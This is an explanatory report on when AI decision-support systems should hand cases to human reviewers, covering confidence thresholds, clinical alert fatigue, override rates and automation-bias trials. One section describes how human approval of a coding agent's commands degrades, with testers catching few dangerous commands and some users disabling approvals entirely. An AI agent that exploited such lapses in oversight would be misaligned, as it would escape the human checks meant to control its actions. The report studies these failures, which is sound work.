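# Over-deferral and under-deferral in AI decision support: how often should a system hand a case to a human?

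## What are over-deferral and under-deferral?

A decision-support system is software that helps people judge individual cases, such as whether a scan shows disease, whether an email is fraudulent, or which diagnosis a medical report supports. Many of these systems can pass a case to a person instead of answering it. Over-deferral is passing on cases for which the drawbacks of human review outweigh its benefits. Under-deferral is answering cases for which the benefits of human review would have outweighed its drawbacks.

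Abstention is when a system chooses to give no answer on a case. Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a person, the reviewer, who then decides. Abstention often involves no reviewer. For example, Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies ranking systems that often fall back on a default, such as a list of popular items, when confidence is low. Strong, Men and Noble (2025) give a clinical example of deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. They built a language-model system that classifies medical reports by disorder and passes its uncertain predictions to a human with some guidance.

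Machine-learning researchers were already working on the idea in 1970, and they mostly call it the "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for a model to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, perhaps because its data lacks the fact that would separate them. The second is novelty, where the case looks unlike anything in the training data, as can happen when a sensor breaks. Neither reason guarantees that a human will do better. If the reviewer lacks the missing fact too, deferral does not reduce the uncertainty.

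For each case, the system usually estimates the risk that its own answer is wrong and defers if that estimate is above a threshold. Many papers equivalently set the threshold on confidence, deferring when confidence is too low. The share of cases that the system answers is its coverage. Coverage trades off against accuracy, since a model can reach near-perfect accuracy by answering only the easiest few cases. Hendrickx and colleagues consider a system inadequate for practical use if it answers nearly every case but does so badly, or if it answers well but answers very few cases.

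### A service with 1,000 cases a day

Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day, and its system sorts them into three bands by confidence. Suppose also that human reviewers are wrong on 5% of the cases they review in each band.

| Band | Cases | System's error rate | Errors if the system answers | Errors if reviewers decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 700 | 1% | 7 | 35 |
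| Middle | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 40% | 40 | 5 |

The service can now choose how far down the confidence scale the system should go on answering.

| Cases deferred | Reviews | Coverage | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Low band | 100 | 90% | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Low and middle bands | 300 | 70% | 7 | 15 | 22 |
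| All | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The first 100 reviews remove 35 errors, about one for every three reviews. The next 200 remove ten more, or one for every twenty. The last 700 add 28 errors.

So a service that leaves the low band to the system under-defers, unless its errors are so cheap that preventing one isn't worth three reviews. The middle band could go either way, depending on whether an error costs more than twenty reviews; the service has to price both before it can call anything over-deferral there. The high band is different. Sending it to reviewers would be over-deferral even if they worked for nothing, because they make five times as many mistakes on those cases as the system does. (This counts every error alike. A service that minds a machine's error more than five times as much as a person's would come out the other way.)

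Too much deferral can therefore reduce accuracy as well as waste labour, but an analysis can easily miss the loss of accuracy. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume that reviewers are perfect and that each review costs one unit. Under that assumption, the four error totals above would be 67, 27, 7 and 0, and over-deferral would only waste time. The accuracy-reject curve, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe as widely used, also leaves out reviewers' mistakes, because it plots accuracy on the cases the system kept against the share it rejected. In the example, the error rate on kept cases falls from 6.7% to 3% to 1% as deferral grows.

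The example has a real counterpart in diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors grade from photographs of the back of the eye. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) reported error rates of roughly 5.5% for doctors alone and 4% for an algorithm alone. The best division of the images between the two lowered the rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so having a doctor review those could add errors but not remove any. Part of the gain came from using the time saved on easy images to have several doctors look at each hard one, which the imaginary service can't do. The 3.5% was calculated from grades that doctors had already given independently, and the arrangement was not tested in a clinic.

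In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 participants online to assign patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital, 20 patients to a task, with two minutes for each. An algorithm placed the patients it was most confident about and left the rest to the participant. Results improved as the algorithm left more patients to the human, peaked at 18 of the 20, and then declined. The best number was all 20 for the most skilled 40% of participants and 15 for the middle fifth. These numbers are high because the experimenters deliberately gave participants better information than the algorithm had, which won't be the case everywhere. Even in other settings, though, the right amount of deferral depends on who receives the cases.

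The decline after 18 also casts doubt on the example's assumption of a constant 5%. The experimenters suspect that people could not manage the last few decisions in the time available. Most work on learning to defer, which trains a system to choose between its own answer and a particular human's, treats human accuracy as fixed, according to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). If reviewers get worse as the queue grows, the totals for 300 and 1,000 reviews are too optimistic.

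### Wasteful outcomes and dangerous ones

Each case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the system answered or deferred and whether its answer was, or would have been, right. The counts below are for the service that defers only its low band.

| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answered** | 873 cases: correct, at no cost in reviewers' time | 27 cases: dangerous, because the error goes out with no review |
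| **Deferred** | 60 cases: wasteful, and a reviewer may spoil a right answer | 40 cases: useful, because a reviewer can catch the error |

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) uses this partition to describe an ideal rejector, which rejects every wrong answer and no right one, and a worst rejector, which does the reverse. It also proposes a score called "classification quality", the share of cases in which the system either keeps a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

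In the example, the score falls from 93.3% with no deferral to 91.3% when the service defers the low band, and to 75.3% when it defers the middle band as well, even though actual errors drop from 67 to 32 to 22. The score falls because it gives a needless review the same weight as an uncaught error, which would be strange for a hospital. Condessa and colleagues offer their measures for problems where no one has specified a cost function, which they regard as the ideal measure when one exists.

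The size of the wasteful cell does not measure over-deferral, nor does the size of the dangerous cell measure under-deferral. The system was right on 60 of the 100 low-band cases and wrong on 40. Reviewers will confirm about 57 of the 60 right answers and spoil three, and they will correct about 38 of the 40 wrong answers and miss two. Review therefore avoids a net 35 errors, and nobody could have picked out the 60 beforehand with the information the system had. Although 62 of the 100 reviews corrected nothing, deferring the band was still right for errors of any ordinary seriousness.

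The seven errors in the high band aren't under-deferral either, because catching them by deferral would take 700 reviews and leave 35 errors instead of seven. They are still dangerous, and may be the most dangerous errors of all, since the system showed no sign of doubt. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a model may be confidently incorrect, so information about its uncertainty cannot reveal every failure. Catching such errors requires evidence other than the system's own confidence.

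Over-deferral and under-deferral are properties of a group of cases that look alike to the system when it decides whether to defer. Knowing how one case turned out is not enough to establish either.

### What confidence has to do, and what loosening means

All of this depends on the bands, which are only as good as the score used to make them. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. In Muric and Minton's example, if a classifier gives a set of cases a probability of 0.95, about 95% of them should be positive. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong.

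A system can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A system that put a 6.7% risk on every one of the 1,000 cases would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deferral, because it would give no reason to hand over one case before another. A system that sorted the cases into the same three bands but stated half the true risk for each, as 0.5%, 5% and 20%, would be poorly calibrated but would discriminate just as well as if it stated the true risks. An operator who knew about the fault could lower the threshold to compensate and hand over the same cases, which is why Hendrickx and colleagues write that an accurate ranking of cases is often enough. An operator who didn't know, and who set the threshold at a 7% risk, would let the system answer the whole middle band, believing its risk to be 5% when it is actually 10%.

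Poor discrimination has no such remedy. Doku proves that demanding more confidence reliably improves accuracy on the answered cases only if no stretch of the confidence scale is more accurate than everything above it. The three bands meet this condition, with 60%, 90% and 99% of their answers right. Film-rating data that Doku split by date did not meet it. The confidence score was a count of past observations, and abstaining by that score broke the pattern of rising accuracy as often as abstaining at random did, apparently because a long history can reflect tastes that people no longer have. A system with a score like that can defer more cases and do worse on the ones it keeps.

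The standard of evidence is how sure a system must be before it answers, and loosening means lowering that standard. Suppose the service sets its threshold at a 5% risk of error, so that it defers the low and middle bands, with 300 reviews and 22 errors a day. Reviewers complain about the load, and the manager raises the threshold to 15%. The system now answers the middle band, so reviews fall to 100 a day and errors rise to 32. This is loosening, because the evidence on the 200 middle cases is as weak as before. It might be the right decision if reviewers are scarce enough, but it should be described as accepting ten more errors a day to avoid 200 reviews.

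A system can also defer fewer cases without lowering the standard of evidence if it gets better at distinguishing low-risk cases from high-risk ones. Suppose one more laboratory value lets the system split the middle band into 150 cases with a 2% risk and 50 with a 34% risk. The band still contains the same 20 wrong answers. With the threshold still at 5%, the system answers the 150 and defers the 50. The service now needs 150 reviews in all, half as many as before, and makes between 17 and 18 errors instead of 22.

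### Deferrals and alerts

Much of what researchers know about people who face too many requests from software concerns alerts. *Alert fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the typical case as a warning to a clinician about a harmful drug interaction or an incorrect dose. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) explains that many of these are "interruptive" alerts, pop-ups that the clinician must acknowledge by taking some action.

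A needless deferral takes more human attention than a false alarm. A false alarm interrupts a clinician who is already making a decision, and the clinician can close the pop-up in a moment and carry on with the order. A deferral gives the reviewer a decision to make, so even when it is needless, the reviewer has to read the full case. The case stays open until somebody decides it, so a tired reviewer cannot dismiss it and can only decide it carelessly.

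Alerting systems and deferring systems also differ when they stay silent. When no alert appears, a clinician still has the chart open and may notice the problem unaided, although users do come to rely on the silence. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that human-factors researchers use "reliance" for the tendency to take the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. When a deferring system stays silent, it has already answered, and perhaps no person will ever see the case.

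Alerts and deferrals also differ in how their value should be measured. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) analyse systems in which a human always decides and the software chooses only whether to show extra information. They prove that, on a limited budget, the best policy shows the information where it most reduces the human's expected error, and never where it would increase that error. An alert fits this description, so its value is the difference between a person's performance with and without the warning, whereas a deferral's value is the difference between the person's performance and the machine's. A pharmacist who already knows about a drug interaction gains nothing from an accurate alert, but may be the right person to receive a deferred case.

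The share of deferrals that turn out to be needed also matters, because people who meet false alarms often enough respond more slowly and less often. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety-critical alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. In the example, the system would have got 40 of every 100 deferred cases wrong in the low band but only 10 of every 100 in the middle band, so middle-band deferrals are closer to alarms in their share of false alarms.

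Clinicians override the vast majority of drug warnings, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that reviewers would approve deferred cases without careful review. This is more plausible for a service that defers many cases of little value, but the finding on drug warnings does not establish it, and it needs its own test.

Selective prediction sits between the two. The system withholds predictions that might harm the person's decision, and the simplest version shows only those whose confidence passes a threshold. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, note that people also call this AI deferral, and their clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". But the clinician was already treating the patient and lost only a piece of advice, so in this report's terms the system abstained. People who simulate such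 designs usually assume that a person who learns of the abstention will decide as they would have without the system. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians and found that it did not fully hold. They chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses, not by using a confidence threshold. They withheld every wrong prediction and, to imitate an imperfect system, a few right ones. The flat 5% for reviewers rests on a similar assumption, that handing over a case does not change the person's judgement.

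## What happens when a system asks for attention too often?

Most evidence on how frequent, low-value requests affect attention comes from hospitals, where software has interrupted doctors and nurses for decades. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many of little value. Hospital records don't show attention directly, so researchers usually measure the override rate, which is the share of alerts that users dismiss without doing what the alert suggests.

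### How often clinicians override alerts

Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, give an override rate of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts and credit the range to a study by Phansalkar and colleagues. The same range appears in a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, where it covers nearly every kind of drug-safety alert, not only interactions. The 49% comes from alerts about definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate then rose to 73% over five years. The 96% comes from drug-interaction alerts in Boston primary care.

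These are the figures for interaction alerts alone in the original studies, as van der Sijs and colleagues tabulate them.

| Original study | Setting | Share of interaction alerts that clinicians overrode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nightingale, 2000 | Teaching hospital, Birmingham | 85% (high-level), 93% (low-level) |
| Peterson, 2001 | Teaching hospital, Boston | 57% (seven life-threatening interactions) |
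| Payne, 2002 | Teaching hospital, Seattle | 88% (critical interactions) |
| Weingart, 2003 | Primary care, Boston | 89% (high-level), 96% (medium-level), 85% (low-level) |
| Taylor, 2004 | Primary care, Montreal | 35% |

The Montreal figure is probably too low, because that study put some interactions into a separate "toxicity" category, where doctors overrode 84% of alerts. Without the Montreal figure, the range for interactions is 57% to 96%. Each hospital graded severity in its own way, so "high-level" may mean different things in different rows.

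Later override rates are no lower on the whole. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The rate was lower in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices that screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones, but clinicians there still accepted only 40% of 24,849 alerts.

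The highest recent override rate comes from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). At a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama, drug-allergy alerts averaged 11 per patient in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts. They overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%). But the alerts were poor. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, usually after the allergy was recorded.

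A prescriber who sees a warning about a drug that the patient took last month has a decent reason to override it. Masud and colleagues also suggest that the prescribers they studied override almost every alert out of habit. Physicians told them informally that they expect these alerts and pick any reason from the menu. Justified overrides and habitual ones would produce the same override rate.

### Overload, habituation and distrust

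*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters with the time and mental capacity they have. If this explanation is right, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts as their workload grows, their work becomes more complex, or they receive more useless alerts. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. In that case, acceptance should peak soon after the alert is introduced and then decline.

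The study used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and roughly 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The findings rest mainly on the reminders because acceptance of drug alerts had almost no room to fall.

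Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, for example from 20% to 14%. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a further 10% relative drop. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. They also found little sign of desensitisation. Of six newly launched reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. It was a flu-shot reminder, which probably became less useful as patients got vaccinated elsewhere.

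Neither null result is very strong. The workload measure was visits per year, so a part-time doctor with one packed clinic a week would count as having a light workload. Six reminders is also a small number. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians who get more reminders per visit, on average, with those who get fewer. It doesn't follow that adding one reminder per visit would cut a clinician's acceptance by 30%. In the same data, each additional drug alert per visit was associated with nearly double the acceptance of reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect a hidden factor, perhaps patients on many medicines. A hidden factor large enough to produce that near doubling could also produce some or all of the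 30% fall.

Other evidence on volume is mixed. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, though they had few studies to compare. But Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent public-health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds that recipients recalled the content by 41%. Because the trial was randomised, it is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the hospital records, but it measured recall of messages rather than whether doctors act on warnings about their patients.

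People may also ignore alerts because they distrust them. Ancker and colleagues treat distrust as part of overload, but the predictions differ, because someone who has learned that an alarm is usually wrong will respond less often even on a quiet day. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is right. If 10 of every 100 alerts matter and a clinician can't tell which ones, a clinician who matches probabilities will respond to about ten, more or less at random, and on average catch one of the ten that matter.

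Distrust explains the New York data at least as well as overload does, because repetition was linked to overrides and yearly workload wasn't. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for that patient. Even those who accepted it the first time overrode 52%, which suggests that the repeats contained little new information. However, Ancker and colleagues didn't directly measure how informative each alert was, and used repetition as a proxy. The distinction matters because extra staff might relieve overload but wouldn't help a reviewer who has correctly learned that most requests are pointless.

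### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning when there is no problem, and a miss is a problem that triggers no warning. Human-factors researchers separate the two because they weaken different habits. False alarms reduce compliance, the tendency to respond when a warning appears, so a nurse who has answered fifty of them may be slow to answer a true one. Misses reduce reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when no warning appears. A nurse who has seen a monitor miss a deteriorating patient may check more often herself, which takes time but guards against the next miss.

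The separation isn't perfect. Ancker and colleagues note that frequent false alarms may also worsen performance on the wider task by dividing people's attention between relevant and irrelevant information.

Reviewers see every case a system defers needlessly, but they may never see the cases it keeps and gets wrong. They could become rightly sceptical of its deferrals while still trusting its own decisions far too much.

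Imperfect warnings can still help. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from 20 studies and put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the automation than without it.

Reliability counts the cases where a system is correctly silent as well as its correct warnings, so the break-even point does not mean that 30% of warnings can acceptably be false, or that a system with a higher share is useless. For example, if ten of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, the software might warn about nine of them and also about 50 of the 990 safe ones. It would be right about 949 prescriptions, a reliability of about 95%, but 50 of its 59 warnings would be false. When the problem is rare, a system can be far above the break-even point and still give clinicians good reason to distrust its warnings.

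### Nurses and bedside alarms

Bedside alarms are a separate problem from pop-up alerts in a patient's record. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, point out that an alarm may come from the patient's condition, a sensor or a technical fault, and that it requires a different response from an alert. They therefore warn against using studies of alarms as direct evidence about alerts.

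The pattern among nurses is nevertheless similar. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews research on monitors that patients wear. Of 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false or useless alarms interrupted staff and added to their work, and some staff responded by ignoring alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. Several studies also linked noisy data and frequent false alarms to poorer clinical decisions. The 14 positive studies are too many to dismiss, and the count doesn't show how large any of the effects were.

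### Does an override harm the patient?

An override can be the right decision. In Medina, the most common reasons physicians gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). If they did what they said, they followed the advice in more than half of the overrides, even though the software recorded them as rejecting it. But they may have just picked a convenient reason, as the Alabama physicians described doing, without acting on the advice. The override rate would be the same either way.

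*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where physicians who received an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could continue with the order. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Inattention can't explain these overrides, because each physician had just discussed the interaction with a pharmacist.

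Studies in which experts reviewed patient charts have found very different rates of appropriate overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which experts judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. Experts within a study usually agreed closely with one another, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the spread. The alerts and the criteria probably differed too much between hospitals.

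In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Among the other 158, the most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much serotonin. The study sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the 32% rate of inappropriate overrides may not hold for other clinicians.

Clinicians seem to tell good alerts from bad ones to some extent. In one New York study reviewed by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors overrode 68% of all dose alerts for patients with kidney problems but 48% of the correct ones, which is still nearly half.

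There is little evidence on what happened to patients after overrides. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug effects. The reviewers list all five as finding an increase after inappropriate overrides. But van der Sijs and colleagues, who reviewed two of the same five studies, report preventable adverse events after 0.8% of overrides in Weingart's study and none in Hsieh's. Across three early studies, adverse events of any kind followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Some of those patients would have been harmed anyway, for instance because no safer treatment existed.

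Masud and colleagues, however, cite a finding that inappropriate overrides raise the risk of an adverse drug event sixfold. The two sets of numbers are compatible, because an inappropriate override could multiply a patient's risk even if most overrides were appropriate and so did no harm.

None of this research isolates the effect of fatigue. All 23 studies were observational, and Xie and colleagues found that much of the wider literature on digital systems and nursing consists of cross-sectional surveys, which measure everything at one moment. If tired clinicians override more alerts in such a survey, the fatigue may have caused the overrides, or a badly designed system may have caused both. The finding that clinicians dismiss most low-value alerts is about as well established as anything in this field. Patients plausibly suffer as a result, and dangerous overrides certainly occur, but nobody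 has a reliable estimate of how much harm alert fatigue itself causes.

### When people stop using the tool

Too many alerts can lead people to get rid of them altogether, which is worse than overriding them, because an overridden alert still appears next time. Van der Sijs and colleagues warn that a high override rate may lead a hospital to switch off a whole group of alerts, including useful ones, and that doctors may come to distrust the ordering system. Ye and Bronstein describe a large academic centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant, and the centre withdrew the system for a redesign. In several of the studies of wearable monitors, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because their earlier experience had been so exhausting.

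People who have given up on an alert system may report no fatigue from it, so a ward full of them would look healthy on a questionnaire that measures only fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant said the record system gave no effective alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

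Reviewers of deferred cases usually can't switch off their queue, but their managers can do something close to it by raising the threshold.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Software developers now face a similar problem. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

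The 97% approval rate is as ambiguous as an override rate. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, and if 97% of them do, then approving 97% is about right. Plans, the outlines of intended work that users can accept or reject, give a better clue to whether users are paying attention. Users reject 39% of plans, according to an Anthropic figure reported by the software blog Hyrax. People who approve nearly all individual commands evidently do read some of what the agent shows them.

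Hyrax also cites a test with known right answers, which the studies of overrides mostly lack. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline is consistent with fatigue, though the commands or the people in long sessions might also have differed from those in short ones. Fatigue would not explain most of the failures, because testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. Either they arrived in the habit of approving or they couldn't recognise the danger. Sending them fewer requests would not help with commands they couldn't judge. Anthropic published the comparison to support replacing the requests with its classifier, so an independent replication would be useful.

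Some developers avoid approval requests entirely. Claude Code has a setting that turns them all off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The Decoder reports that, in a separate Anthropic study, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Fatigue may explain some of that increase, but users may also have come to trust the agent after seeing it do well.

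## What do clinicians do with weak advice, and with advice withheld?

A system that seldom defers takes up little of people's attention, but more of its answers rest on weak evidence. Bad answers do harm mainly when people follow them, and in experiments people often do. This tendency to follow a machine's bad advice is called automation bias, and doctors have it too.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

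In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was wrong when they could see the evidence against it. They analysed responses from 223 physicians, recruited online for two experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. Labels supposedly from an AI system marked 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

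| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
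| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

Because they followed the labels, physicians in the first experiment left an average of only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. But a lack of comparisons can't fully explain their ratings of the drug, because physicians in the second experiment left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still gave a useless drug a rating of 47.

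Whether or not an AI system is involved, people often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. Neither experiment had a group of physicians who saw no labels, so we can't attribute all of that 47 to the labels, only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients.

Physicians who thought well of AI, or who rated this system as reliable, were no more likely than others to give the drug. An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), also found that people's opinion of AI did little to protect them from wrong advice. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports that radiologists in that experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, although humans had written all of it. Clinicians' diagnoses still became less accurate when the advice was wrong.

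Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental. Doctors are also trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. On a real ward, they could check the label against the patient's history and their own knowledge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial in Pakistan, whose protocol Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trust or Verify?*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted to. Half of the physicians had access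 to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

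But the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial shows only how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with correct advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better with no advice, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether a system should abstain.

The same team then kept the weak advice but warned physicians about it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the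 benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Because half of the advice was wrong, physicians also had far more errors to catch than they would with a good system.

### When the system withholds its weak predictions

Jabbour and colleagues included the comparison the Pakistani trials lacked. They measured how well 259 clinicians did with no AI, with wrong AI predictions, and with those predictions replaced by a message saying that the model "defers to you".

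The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Doctors usually trace it to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and some patients have more than one of these conditions, or none. Each case therefore required separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The AI system scored each condition separately from 0 to 100, so it could withhold its prediction about pneumonia and still show the one about heart failure.

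Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the predictions with the unreliable ones withheld. Of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients, 28 were unreliable, and only about 10% of those were right. The results below are for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
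| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treated without need) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment, got none) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False-negative diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points compared with no advice, so the system should have abstained in these cases. Withholding the predictions recovered five of the 12 points. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant.

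Withholding advice eliminated the extra needless treatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the AI abstained, about as many as when it gave them wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, and cite a review of what happens when patients with severe bacterial infections get the right antibiotics late.

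The evidence of harm is limited because it comes from treatment decisions, whereas the researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and withholding advice restored that almost completely. False-negative diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but the paper doesn't mark that rise as significant. For treatment decisions, the rise in false negatives was significant at the 5% level. It is reasonable to give these decisions weight because treatment is what affects patients, but the result needs a replication with missed treatment as the main outcome.

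The system showed the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were correct, to everyone in both AI groups. Treatment accuracy on those conditions was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with selective prediction. Weighting the two sets of results by the number of predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the unreliable ones withheld. So selective prediction had the highest overall accuracy, even though clinicians missed more of the treatments for which the AI's prediction was withheld.

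### Why the message may have changed decisions

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making clinicians in that group pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before going on. The correct answer was that the system might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that clinicians should judge for themselves. But people can pass a test like that and still misread the message a few minutes later.

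The other explanation is availability bias, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think more about heart failure.

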